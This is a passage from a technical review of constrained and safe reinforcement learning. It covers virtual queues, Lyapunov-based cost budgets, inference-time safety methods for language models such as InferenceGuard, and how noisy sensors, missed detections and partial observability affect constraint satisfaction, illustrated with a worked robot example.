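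One way to keep a guarantee is to limit what the neural network can change. Rashwan, Briggs and Budd (2025), in *A neural drift-plus-penalty algorithm for network power allocation and routing*, study networks that forward data from nodes with long queues to nodes with short ones. They replace the queue lengths with values computed by a neural network. They prove that the queues remain stable whenever the traffic leaves some spare capacity, provided these values never differ from the true queues by more than a fixed amount b. The penalty then exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant plus a multiple of b, all divided by V. The robot would decide using a value that is always within b of Z(t), so it would still start going slow in clutter when Z(t) was between 6V − b and 6V + b, however poor the neural network was.

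Rashwan and colleagues enforce the limit through the network's output layer and compare it with a version that has no limit. In one configuration without a penalty, 83.2% of the data was still waiting after 100 steps with the limit and 82.0% without it. The best hand-designed rule left 85.7% waiting. Under another scheduling method, the unlimited version left 95.6% waiting, compared with 85.9% for the limited one. But when traffic was heavier than in training, the unlimited version consistently had the shortest queues. Runs of 100 steps are too short to show whether a queue would grow forever, so these results measure early delay and don't test the stability guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the controller solves each step's optimization exactly, but a second neural network sets the transmission power, and its errors can grow with the queues.

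Putting the drift into the reward is easier, but the theorems then no longer apply automatically. Younesi, Najafabadi Samani and colleagues (2025), in *Splitwise*, train a policy to divide the computation of a language model between a small device and the cloud. Their queue holds waiting requests, and the penalty combines delay, energy use and lost accuracy. The reward is

−(V × drift + penalty),

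with V on the drift, whereas the standard rule puts it on the penalty. A larger V here gives more weight to short queues and less to performance. Yet Younesi and colleagues state the usual bounds, with a performance gap of B/V and a queue that grows with V. For their reward, the standard argument would give a gap of B × V and a queue bound that shrinks as V grows. Their proof sketch for the queue bound also takes for granted that the policy learns to reduce the drift when queues are long.

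They also lower V as the queue grows, to give stability more priority. This would work if V multiplied the penalty, but it multiplies the drift, so lowering it can give stability less priority. Under their settings, V is about 3.7 with ten requests waiting and 0.17 with 50. The pressure to shorten the queue is V times its length, so it falls from about 37 to 8.

In the experiments, the complete system stayed stable at 8.5 requests per second. Without the drift term it was unstable at 6, so the term evidently helped. With a fixed V, the system stayed stable at only 7.2. This last result is hard to reconcile with the printed formula, and the software may adjust V differently.

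## Lyapunov functions and cost budgets defined on states

A virtual queue rises only after something unsafe has happened, so an agent that learns with one tends to exceed its budget early on. A second family of Lyapunov methods acts in advance, using a function of the agent's state to limit what the agent may do next. If the agent respects the limit at every state, the whole run meets its constraint, even while the agent is still learning. This requires knowing, or estimating well, where each action leads.

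### Choosing among safe controllers

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) designed their agent's controllers so that the agent stays safe no matter how it switches between them.

Suppose every controller lowers the same function L by at least 0.5 per step until the system reaches its target. If L starts at 50, the system arrives within 100 steps even if the agent picks controllers at random. Learning affects only how quickly or efficiently it gets there. If each controller lowered a different function, one could undo the progress of another.

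Kushwaha and Biron report that restricting the agent to such controllers also sped up learning in Perkins and Barto's experiments. But an engineer must supply the controllers, and the agent cannot do better than the best way of combining them.

### Turning an episode's budget into a condition at each state

A cost budget allows some unsafe actions, so the agent needs a function that limits them. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) constructs one for a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with episodes of limited length. The expected total cost of an episode may not exceed d.

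Suppose the robot that chose between two routes now makes ten trips per episode, each starting at a junction and taking two steps. Per trip, the shortcut through the crowd earns 2 and leads to 0.10 expected unsafe actions, while the long way earns 0.8 and leads to none. A budget of 0.01 per step allows d = 0.2 expected unsafe actions over the 20 steps. The robot should therefore take the shortcut with probability 0.2 at each junction, which earns 10.4 per episode on average.

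The function L(x) is an allowance for the expected cost from state x to the end of the episode. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- L is zero when the episode is over.
- L is at most d at the start.
- At every state x in between, c(x) + E[L(next state)] ≤ L(x), where c(x) is the expected cost in state x.

Applying the last condition step by step gives

L(start) ≥ c(x₀) + E[L(x₁)] ≥ c(x₀) + E[c(x₁)] + E[L(x₂)] ≥ …

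By the end of the episode, L is zero and the right side is the expected total cost, so this total is at most L(start), which is at most d. Once L is fixed, the agent can check the third condition at each state separately, and any policy that satisfies it at every state stays within the budget.

### Building the function from a safe policy

To find such a function, Chow and colleagues start from a policy that already meets the constraint. They define L(x) as the expected sum of c + e from x to the end of the episode under that policy, where e(x) ≥ 0 is an extra allowance at each state. The extra allowances may add up to at most the unspent budget, which is d minus the policy's own expected cost. With this L, the third condition becomes

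E[L(next state)] under the new policy − E[L(next state)] under the current policy ≤ e(x).

So at each state, the new policy may raise the expected future cost by at most e(x).

If the robot starts by always taking the long way, its whole budget of 0.2 is unused. Spreading that budget evenly over 20 steps gives e = 0.01. L is 0.10 higher in the crowd than at the same point on the long way, so taking the shortcut with probability p raises the expected L by 0.10p. The robot can therefore use a p of up to 0.1.

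Safe policy iteration repeats this procedure. In each round it computes the current policy's expected cost, builds a new L from it, and picks the policy that improves the reward most among those that L permits:

| Round | Allowance per step | Probability of the shortcut | Expected unsafe actions per episode | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9.2 |
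| 2 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 10.1 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 10.4 |

Every policy in the table meets the constraint, so the robot could use any of them while it learns. In each round, if the current policy is within budget, the L built from it is at most d at the start, so any policy that L permits is also within budget and can serve as the basis for the next round. The reward never falls, because the extra allowances are never negative and the current policy is always among those permitted.

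The robot uses only half of its unspent budget per round because half of the allowance goes to the second step of each trip, where it has no choice. If the allowance were 0.02 at each junction and zero elsewhere, the robot would reach p = 0.2 in the first round.

Chow and colleagues choose the allowances with a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear limits. Theirs maximizes the sum of e(x) over all states, on the reasoning that larger allowances permit more policies. The solution puts the entire allowance on the state that the current policy visits least, because each unit of allowance uses the least of the budget there. This works badly for the robot. After round 1, the least visited states are those in the crowd, each with 0.1 expected visits per episode. One of them would receive an allowance of 0.1/0.1 = 1 and the junctions would receive nothing, so the robot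 would stay at p = 0.1 forever. In the first round, the program has no finite solution because the robot never visits the crowd. Chow and colleagues also describe the even spread used in the table, and their learning algorithms rely on it.

Chow and colleagues prove that the permitted policies include an optimal one if the starting policy is close enough to it. This condition is hard to check without knowing the optimal policy, and it can be extremely strict. If the robot's probability of taking the shortcut is g below 0.2, the theorem requires 4g ≤ 0.05g, which holds only if g is zero. The proof that every policy stays within budget doesn't need this condition. In the robot example, safe policy iteration approaches the optimum even when the condition fails, but they have no general proof that it does so.

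### Results in a grid world

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25 × 25 grid. An agent has to reach a goal in as few moves as possible, and each move slips to a random neighboring cell with probability 0.05. The agent can pass through obstacles, but each step on one adds 1 to its cost. In the standard setting, obstacles cover 30% of the grid, and the agent's cost may average at most 5 per episode.

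In the first experiments, the algorithms had the true transition probabilities, and the share of obstacles varied from 0 to 50%, with 20 trials per setting. Safe policy iteration met the constraint and performed well at every density. Safe value iteration, a related method that updates its value estimates and the function L together, also met the constraint but performed worse as obstacles became denser. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but began to exceed the limit at high densities. Two older methods, which replace the constraint with a stricter one that is easier to enforce, stayed within the limit but hardly improved on the cautious starting policy.

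In a second set of experiments, neural networks learned from experience, with a limit of either one or five obstacle steps. Their input was either the agent's coordinates or an image of the map. One network estimated the future cost of each action and another estimated the number of steps left; the two estimates together give L. At each sampled state, the algorithm calculated the best permitted action probabilities, then trained a policy network to imitate them.

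Chow and colleagues made the task harder by starting from a random policy, so the guarantee didn't apply at first. Once an algorithm had found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian method often earned less reward and was more likely to exceed the limit during training, even after an extensive search to tune its multiplier. These results support the Lyapunov method's main advantage, safety during training, but only in one small environment.

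### Continuous actions

Motor torques and steering angles vary continuously, so the Lyapunov condition has to hold at infinitely many states and average over infinitely many actions. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) replace the condition with a linear approximation and offer two ways to enforce that approximation.

The first method lets an ordinary learning algorithm update the policy network, then moves the network's parameters back to values that satisfy the approximate conditions. The second method adds a layer to the network that corrects each action. Suppose the current policy drives at speed 1, each extra unit of speed raises expected future cost by 0.02, and the allowed increase is 0.01. If the network proposes a speed of 2, the added layer reduces it to 1.5.

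They tested both methods on simulated robots and indoor navigation, comparing them with the Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimization, an earlier algorithm that also aims for safety during training. They report that their methods balanced performance and constraint satisfaction better, and that the policies carried over to a real Fetch robot. But they claim only near-satisfaction of the constraint, because the proof that each update is safe ignores approximation errors. To guard against those errors, they add an update rule that lowers the constraint cost.

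### When the estimates are wrong

If the junction robot underestimates a risk, it can exceed its budget. Suppose it estimates the risk in the crowd at 0.05 when the true risk is 0.10. Safe policy iteration then leads it to take the shortcut with probability 0.4. It calculates 0.2 expected unsafe actions per episode, exactly its budget, but the true expected number is 0.4. The method counts predicted costs, so the robot keeps exceeding its budget until it corrects its estimate. A virtual queue would correct for this error, because it counts actual unsafe actions.

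One solution is to plan for the worst error that the data allow. Kushwaha and Biron describe a 2017 method by Berkenkamp and colleagues that takes a Lyapunov function as given and learns how the system moves. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a range of uncertainty to each prediction. For every state on a grid, the method computes the highest value L could have after the next step. This value must be below the current one by more than

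τ × [K_L × K_f × (K_π + 1) + K_L],

where τ is the grid spacing and the three constants limit how sharply L, the system's motion and the policy can vary. The margin is needed because the method checks only grid points, and L must also fall in between.

The verified region is the largest set of states with L below some level in which every grid point passes the test. Since L falls throughout this region, the system cannot leave it. As the agent collects data there, the uncertainty shrinks, more states pass, and the region can grow. Such a method uses no cost budget, because it aims to prevent the agent from ever leaving the region.

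If all three constants are 1 and the spacing is 0.01, L must fall by more than 0.03 at every grid point. L can't fall that much where it is below 0.03, so states near the target would need a finer grid. But a grid with 100 values for each of the cart-pole's four state variables already has 100 million points.

The method also needs a safe policy to start with. Kushwaha and Biron call this dependence a critical gap, particularly for real robots, whose failures are costly. Chow and colleagues suggest starting with the policy that minimizes safety cost, but finding that policy may require unsafe exploration.

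Researchers have also trained neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions, for example by penalizing any increase in L between observed states. Such a network may satisfy the Lyapunov conditions on its training states but violate them on others. Without a model of the dynamics, the algorithm has to estimate L's rate of change by dividing the difference between successive values by the time step, which amplifies noise. With steps of 0.01 seconds, an error of 0.01 in the difference becomes an error of 1 per second in the rate.

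According to Kushwaha and Biron's review, research has moved since 2017 from model-based to model-free methods. Since 2022 the most active area has been combining Lyapunov functions with barrier functions, which keep a system from leaving a safe set. Systems with many state variables or incomplete observations remain difficult for all of these methods. The review lists more than two dozen Lyapunov methods, most of them tested on pendulums, grid worlds and simulated robots.

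### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Chow and colleagues limit only an episode's expected cost. To keep every episode within budget, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to the agent's state. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, define it as

z(0) = d, z(t+1) = (z(t) − c(t))/γ.

Without discounting, γ is 1. The agent receives its normal reward while z is positive and an infinite penalty otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for the best policy without a separate constraint or Lagrange multiplier.

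Suppose the two-speed robot again has a budget of ten unsafe actions in 1,000 steps. The two thresholds from the earlier sections still apply, so it should go fast in clutter only if losing a unit of budget would lower its best expected future reward by less than 6, and on a clear step only if the loss would be less than 120. But that loss now depends on how many units and steps are left. With only one unsafe action left, the robot should go fast in clutter only during the last 12 steps. On clear steps, it should go fast whenever it has any budget left.

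### A safety budget for each response

Ji and colleagues apply this idea to language models, which write a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt and the response so far, together with the remaining budget, and each action adds a token. A reward model scores how helpful the finished response is, and a cost model scores how harmful the text is. Their system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and works in blocks of 32 tokens:

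1. It samples 128 possible continuations.
2. It scores them, with a large penalty for any that exceed the budget.
3. If none is safe, it tries again and avoids tokens that it has just used in the same positions.
4. It keeps the best quarter and continues from there.

One version also uses a critic, a smaller network with about 0.7 billion parameters. The critic predicts whether a partial response will finish within budget and how helpful it will be.

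They tested InferenceGuard on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with a budget of 10 per response. Alpaca-7B has no safety training, while Beaver-7B-v3 does. Beam search, the main comparison in this table, also samples 128 continuations and keeps the best, but it doesn't retry:

| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Alpaca: reward | Beaver: within budget | Beaver: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
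| Model alone | 29.5% | 6.15 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| Beam search with a fixed price on cost | 50.2% | 6.58 | 87.4% | 8.63 |
| Beam search with remaining budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 97.4% | 10.31 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

On Alpaca, tracking the budget raised the share of safe responses by about 9 percentage points compared with a fixed penalty. InferenceGuard added another 29 points, which suggests that retrying mattered more there. With the critic, it took 71 seconds per response, compared with 1.1 seconds for Alpaca alone.

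A method can have a low average cost and still exceed the budget often. On Alpaca, beam search with a fixed penalty on cost had an average cost of −1.02, while the version that tracked the budget averaged 0.64. Yet half of the fixed-penalty version's responses exceeded the budget, compared with 41% for the other version.

### What "almost surely" depends on

Ji and colleagues prove that their approach is safe "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, but 9% of Alpaca's responses exceeded the budget. The theorem concerns an ideal policy that minimizes expected cost, with an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. Any positive probability of exceeding it would make the expected cost infinite, so if the policy's expected cost is finite, it stays within budget with probability 1.

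The theorem applies only if some policy never exceeds the budget. The two-speed robot has such a policy because going slow is never unsafe. If going slow carried even a tiny risk, every policy could exceed the budget of ten unsafe actions, so every expected cost would be infinite and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

InferenceGuard also differs from the ideal policy because it uses a finite penalty and searches a limited number of samples. If the last round of retries produces no safe continuation, it uses an unsafe one. The theory assumes that costs are never negative, but many of the average costs in the experiments are. Unless the software sets negative scores to zero, harmless text could restore budget that harmful text had used.

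Even the ideal policy would be safe only according to the cost model. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to guide the search and to measure safety, so the 100% for Beaver means that every response's cost score was within the budget. Some responses could still be harmful if the cost model scored them too low.

### One price for all responses

The fixed prices in these comparisons were set by hand, usually at 5. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate the price instead. Their method scores each response by r − λc, where r is its helpfulness, c its harmfulness and λ a Lagrange multiplier. They choose λ by minimizing

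g(λ) = β × E[log E[exp((r − λc)/β)]] + λτ.

The inner average is over the original model's responses to a prompt, and the outer average is over prompts. τ is the limit on expected cost, and a larger β keeps the output closer to the original model. The slope of g at λ equals τ minus the expected cost at that λ. Expected cost falls as λ rises, so a binary search over λ, using sample responses, finds the value at which expected cost equals τ.

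The calculation of λ applies to an ideal sampler that makes each complete response more or less likely according to its score. Chittepu and colleagues consider it exact for methods that sample whole responses, such as best-of-N, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. But best-of-N only approximates the ideal sampler, so its actual cost still needs checking. They checked it with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B on BeaverTails, another safety dataset. Responses exceeded the cost limit when λ was below the calculated value. Higher values met the limit but made responses less helpful. They describe the calculated λ as a heuristic for methods that score each token as the model writes.

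They also bound the error in λ from using a finite sample, but the constants are very large. If scores lie between −1 and 1, λ is at most 2, and β is 1, then it would take about 670 billion responses per prompt to reduce just one of the bound's three terms to 0.1.

In tests on 1,024 prompts, best-of-N with the calculated λ had the best trade-off among the methods that leave the language model unchanged. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model under a similar constraint, did better. These rankings come from reward and cost models. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses, changing λ made almost no difference to best-of-N's results. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishing helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves little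 independent evidence that the calculated λ made best-of-N's responses less harmful.

Their constraint is also much weaker than the one Ji and colleagues aim for, because it limits only the average cost over all prompts and responses. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero, so harmless responses can offset a very harmful one. InferenceGuard prevents this by giving each response its own budget.

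Neither method becomes more cautious after a run of harmful responses. InferenceGuard starts each response with a full budget, and Chittepu and colleagues fix λ before deployment. If users begin to send more dangerous prompts, the average cost can exceed the limit and stay above it. As a precaution, Chittepu and colleagues suggest repeatedly resampling the calibration prompts to choose a higher λ, but they have no proof that this is enough.

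## What noisy state estimates do to the constraint

A robot's camera may mistake a cluttered path for a clear one, which distorts the risk estimate the robot uses to choose its speed. If its bumper fails to register a collision, the software adds too little to the virtual queue. The queue can compensate for large errors in the choice of speed, but a systematic error in what the software records shifts the true rate of unsafe actions by the same amount.

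### Errors in the recorded cost

Let ĉ(t) be the cost that the software records at step t, and c(t) the true cost. The queue contains only recorded costs, so summing its updates bounds their average. Adding the difference between true and recorded cost to both sides gives

average true cost ≤ ε + [Z(T) − Z(0)]/T + average of (c(t) − ĉ(t)).

If the errors are independent and average zero, the last term shrinks toward zero over time. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per step, it is typically around 0.005 after 10,000 steps and 0.0005 after a million. The main risk from such noise is lower reward, because the queue fluctuates more. The noise adds 0.125 to the constant B, raising it from about 0.012 to 0.137, so the robot needs a V about eleven times as large to keep the same bound on lost reward.

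The error from a biased estimate does not shrink over time. If the software records 0.003 too little per step on average, the true rate can stay at 0.013 forever without the queue showing a problem.

An estimate that is right on average can still produce a bias if the robot uses the same number both to choose its speed and to update its queue. Suppose the true risk of going fast on a cluttered step is 0.10, but the robot estimates it at 0.05 or 0.15 with equal probability. The robot goes fast mostly when the estimate is 0.05, so the risks it records are mostly too low. The queue settles around 4V, where the robot goes fast on every cluttered step with the low estimate and on one in 15 with the high estimate. The recorded average is 0.01, while the true rate is 0.0147. Recording either a second, independent estimate or the actual outcome would remove this bias.

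### Unsafe actions that the monitor misses

Outcomes also have to be detected. If a monitor misses a fraction f of unsafe actions, the queue holds the detected rate to ε, and the true rate can be as high as

ε/(1 − f).

If a monitor misses 20% of unsafe actions, a 1% budget for unsafe actions allows an actual rate of 1.25%. The designer can correct for this by lowering the budget to 0.8% or by counting each detected unsafe action as 1.25 unsafe actions.

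Both corrections require the right f, which depends on what the robot is doing. Suppose the monitor catches every unsafe action on clear steps but only half of those in clutter. If the designer tests it while the robot goes fast only on clear steps, the monitor misses nothing, so the designer keeps the full budget. The robot then goes fast on 60% of cluttered steps, because each fast step there adds only half its real risk to the queue. The true rate of unsafe actions rises to 1.6%, and the monitor misses 37.5% of them.

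False alarms have the opposite effect. A monitor that flags 0.5% of safe steps uses up half the robot's budget, which cuts its reward from 0.916 to 0.886. One that flags 2% makes the queue grow even if the robot always goes slow, so it ends up going slow forever. When unsafe actions are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can easily exceed the whole budget.

### Errors in the estimated risk

Suppose the record is correct and only the choice is wrong. If the choice is never more than a fixed amount C worse than the minimum, the error only adds C to the constant B. Neely calls such a choice a C-additive approximation and allows for it because an exact minimum doesn't always exist. *Low Power Dynamic Scheduling for Computing Systems*, a 2011 paper on tasks of varying length, states that its algorithm still meets every constraint for any finite C.

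Errors in estimated risk are more troublesome because the rule multiplies risk by the queue. Suppose every estimate is within e of the true risk. The estimate may be too low for the action the robot picks and too high for the best one, so the choice can be worse than the minimum by up to 2eZ(t). Comparing it with a policy that has slack δ and expected lost reward ℓ′ now gives

drift + V × expected lost reward ≤ B + Vℓ′ − (δ − 2e)Z(t).

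The queue stays stable if the slack δ is greater than twice the error e. With a slack of 0.01 and an error of 0.004, only 0.002 of slack is left, so the bound on the average queue becomes five times as large. The reward bound also gains a term of 2e times the average queue, divided by V. Raising V doesn't make this term disappear, because the average queue is of order V.

Slack can't exceed the budget, because costs can't be negative. The condition therefore requires every risk estimate to be accurate to within half the budget, or 0.005 for the robot. This is a strict requirement, but it is sufficient, not necessary. Estimating a risk of 0.10 as 0.05 is an error ten times the limit, yet as an earlier section showed, it only moves the robot's threshold from 6V to 12V.

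A condition on relative errors explains this better. If every estimate is within a factor k of the true risk, the same comparison shows that the queue is stable whenever some policy has an expected risk below ε/k². Going slow carries no risk, so the robot's estimates can be wrong by any fixed factor. The constraint can fail only if the robot estimates that a risky action has zero risk, because then no queue is large enough to stop the robot from taking it.

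Errors in estimated reward are less dangerous because the queue doesn't multiply them. If each error is at most r, the robot may lose up to 2r in reward per step, but it still meets the constraint.

### A sensor that misses half the clutter

Suppose the robot's sensor reads half of all cluttered steps as clear, at random, and never makes the opposite mistake. It then reads "clear" on 90% of steps, and one in nine of those is really cluttered. Going fast on a clear reading is unsafe with probability

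(0.8 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.10)/0.9 = 0.0156,

about three times the 0.005 that the robot expects if it trusts its sensor.

If the software adds this predicted risk to the queue, going fast on every clear reading appears to use only 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0045 of the 0.01 budget. The remaining 0.0055 seems to allow going fast on 55% of cluttered readings. The recorded average then equals the budget exactly, but the true rate is 0.014 + 0.0055 = 0.0195, nearly double the budget. The robot also earns more than the best policy within the budget, so neither its reward nor its queue reveals the violation.

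If the software records actual outcomes, the queue keeps rising until the robot slows down enough. The true rate stays at 1%, but noisy readings reduce the reward the robot can get within that limit. Going fast on every clear reading would give a rate of 1.4%, so the robot can go fast on only 71% of them and must go slow on every cluttered reading. The best possible reward is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.714 = 0.786.

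| Sensor | What the queue records | Risk assumed on a clear reading | Queue level | True unsafe rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Outcomes | 0.005 | 6V | 1.00% | 0.916 |
| Misses half the clutter | Predicted risk | 0.005 | 6V | 1.95% | 0.973 |
| Misses half the clutter | Outcomes | 0.005 | 120V | 1.00% | 0.786 |
| Misses half the clutter | Outcomes | 0.0156 | 39V | 1.00% | 0.786 |

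The wrong risk model in the third row doesn't reduce the long-run reward, but it makes the early excess much larger. With V = 1 and an empty starting queue, the robot takes about 29,000 steps to reach its long-run level, compared with about 8,600 with the correct risk. By then it has taken about 120 more unsafe actions than its budget allows, instead of 39.

A robot that learns its risks from experience would correct the model without knowing that its sensor is faulty. It only has to track the fraction of times that going fast after a clear reading turns out unsafe, which tends towards 0.0156. Neely's max-weight learning similarly uses estimates from past outcomes to make decisions and actual penalties to update the queues. The conformal method in the next section instead adjusts the agent's caution directly from its observed errors.

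### Costs that arrive late

Sometimes the record is correct but late, for example because someone has to review an incident before it counts. *Distributed stochastic optimization via correlated scheduling*, from 2013, studies drift-plus-penalty control with penalties that the controller observes D steps after they occur. All constraints still hold in the long run, since every cost eventually enters the queue. The expected average penalty is within

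B(1 + 2D)/V

of the best possible, plus a term that fades with time. With a delay of ten steps, V has to be 21 times as large to give the same bound as before, which also lengthens the queue.

Unsafe actions still awaiting review matter more in a short run. If reviews take 1,000 steps, the robot can go fast everywhere for that long and take about 24 unsafe actions before the first one raises its queue.

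### Beliefs

A single reading from a faulty sensor is weak evidence, but several readings together can be strong. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but don't fully reveal it. The agent can summarize everything it has observed and done in a belief, its probability distribution over the possible states. After each action and observation, it updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

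new belief in x′ ∝ P(observation | x′) × Σ P(x′ | x, action) × old belief in x,

where the sum runs over all previous states x and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The expected cost of an action is its cost in each state, weighted by the belief.

Suppose clutter now comes in stretches. A cluttered step follows another with probability 0.9, and a clear step leads to a cluttered one with probability 0.025, so the way is still cluttered 20% of the time. After a cluttered reading the robot knows that it is in clutter. If the sensor then starts to read "clear", the belief changes as follows:

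| Clear readings since the last cluttered one | Belief that the way is cluttered | Risk of going fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.083 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.061 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.040 |
| 4 | 21% | 0.025 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.016 |

A robot without memory would assign a risk of 0.0156 to each of these steps and could earn at most 0.786 within its budget, as before. A robot that uses its belief can save its budget for the safer steps. Its best policy is to go slow on cluttered readings and go fast on 12% of steps with one clear reading since the last cluttered one and on all steps with two or more. This earns 0.911, almost as much as with a perfect sensor.

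If the model behind the belief is correct, predicted risk is correct on average, given everything the robot has observed. The queue could then record predicted risk instead of outcomes, which would reduce random noise. But a wrong model would bias the record again, so recording outcomes is safer wherever a monitor can detect them.

### Constraints under partial observation

Adding cost limits to a POMDP gives a constrained POMDP. When actions also change the state, the agent has to plan over infinitely many possible beliefs. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, avoid this by having the agent remember only its last n actions and n + 1 observations. Each possible memory window becomes a state in an ordinary CMDP.

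Forgetting changes the estimated cost of a policy as well as its estimated reward, so a policy that appears to meet the constraint may violate it in reality. Zaccaria and colleagues assume that each new action and observation shrinks the difference between any two beliefs to at most a fraction 1 − κ of what it was. The true and estimated values of a policy's discounted cost then differ by at most

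2(1 − κ)ⁿ/(1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor. If the designer lowers the budget by this amount, every policy that meets the constraint in the approximate model also meets it in reality. Some policy must still have slack in the approximate model, which the proof ensures if the original slack is more than twice the error. This is the same factor of two as in the condition on risk estimates above.

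When the budget allows unsafe actions only rarely, this can take a long memory. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 1% per step corresponds to a discounted total of 1, so the slack is at most 1. If κ is 0.5, the agent must remember 16 past actions before twice the error drops below 1. With only two actions and two observations, there are about 8.6 billion possible windows of that length.

The assumption about beliefs can also fail in simple cases. In the table above, one more clear reading turns beliefs of 100% and 82% into 82% and 59%, so the difference grows from 18 to 23 points. Further clear readings then bring the two beliefs together. Zaccaria and colleagues note that their results extend to a weaker assumption, which only requires differences to shrink over several steps.

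Their learning algorithm alternates between improving the policy under the current weight on cost and adjusting that weight. Averaged over K rounds, the lost reward and the constraint violation are at most of order 1/√K, plus terms for limited memory and for errors in the estimated values. Error in the estimated cost adds directly to the bound on the violation, much as bias in the recorded cost does with a virtual queue. They describe this as the first such guarantee for learning in constrained POMDPs. The guarantee covers the average over rounds, so individual policies, including the last one, may exceed the budget.

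The algorithm was tested on a 7 × 7 grid where the agent receives one of five observations, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", instead of its position. In the main experiment, which used exact policy values in the approximate model, the lost reward and the violation both moved close to zero, and longer memory brought them closer. This agrees with the theory, but it tests only the effect of limited memory, not the errors from learning values by trial.

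### Planning with a search tree

If the agent has a model or a simulator, it can instead plan from its current belief. It builds a tree of possible actions and observations, estimates reward and cost along each branch, takes the best first action, and plans again. One such planner, CC-POMCP, weights cost by a Lagrange multiplier and raises the multiplier when the expected cost at the root of the tree exceeds the budget.

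The 2024 paper *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* criticizes CC-POMCP for using the same penalty weight throughout the search tree, when the right weight may differ between branches. The two-speed robot, for example, has a budget of ten unsafe actions over 1,000 steps. The weight should be much higher in a branch where it has already used eight than in one where it has used none. A single weight makes the robot take too many risks in the first branch and act too cautiously in the second, and both errors distort its estimate of its first action's value.

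Replanning at every step can cause a different problem. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) points out that a planner performs worse if its current search ignores the fact that later searches will also enforce the constraint.

Both kinds of planner can still average a small chance of great danger with a large chance of safety. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) replaces the expected cost under the belief with its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over only the worst outcomes. After the half-blind sensor reads "clear", the robot's expected risk is 0.0156. Averaged over only the worst 20% of its belief, the risk is 0.058, because clutter makes up more than half of that 20%.

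This kind of caution gives up a lot of reward when the designer only needs to meet an average budget. If the queue recorded the higher figure, the robot would go fast on only 19% of clear readings and earn 0.504 instead of 0.786, with a true unsafe rate of 0.27%. The caution makes more sense when states in the tail of the belief could cause harm that later caution can't offset.

### Learning with an estimate of uncertainty

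Learned risk estimates are least reliable in situations that were rare in training. Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, try to detect such situations and choose actions accordingly. They add two components to the Lyapunov method of Chow and colleagues, which limits how much a new policy may raise the expected future cost at each state.

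A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, processes the history of observations, actions and costs. It serves as the agent's memory, in place of an explicit belief. A group of smaller networks then uses its output to predict the probability of violating the constraint over the next few steps. Each network trains on a different random sample of the data, and random parts of each are switched off for every prediction. If the predictions differ widely, the agent has probably seen little data like the current situation. It picks the actions with the lowest value of

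λₑ × average predicted probability + λᵥ × standard deviation of the predictions.

With a positive λᵥ, the agent avoids actions whose risk is uncertain. But Jeddi and colleagues report using λᵥ = −2000, which they call a relatively small value. A negative weight makes the agent prefer uncertain actions, the opposite of the risk-averse rule they describe. They say they wanted the agent to explore, and that the Lyapunov component keeps exploration safe. But that component guarantees safety only if it starts from a safe policy, which their method is meant not to need. The minus sign may also be a misprint.

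Jeddi and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds. The first was much like the one Chow and colleagues used, with stationary obstacles and a limit of one or five collisions per trip. Jeddi and colleagues report that their agent met the limit from the earliest episodes, while Chow and colleagues' method met it only by the end of training. In the second, eight obstacles moved at random on a 16 × 16 grid, the agent could observe only a 5 × 8 window, and the limit was ten collisions. Jeddi and colleagues' agent again learned a safe policy. Chow and colleagues' method exceeded the limit during training but met it by the end, and two Lagrangian methods never met it.

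It is hard to tell what caused the improvement because none of the tests removes only the transformer or only the uncertainty estimate. Memory alone could explain much of the advantage in the second grid world. The reported curves also come from training, so they provide little evidence of how the method performs in the unfamiliar situations that motivated it.

Disagreement between networks can't reveal an error they all share. If a monitor missed half of the collisions in clutter, every network would train on the same faulty record, and all of them could estimate the risk there at half its true value.

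### When observing uses up the budget

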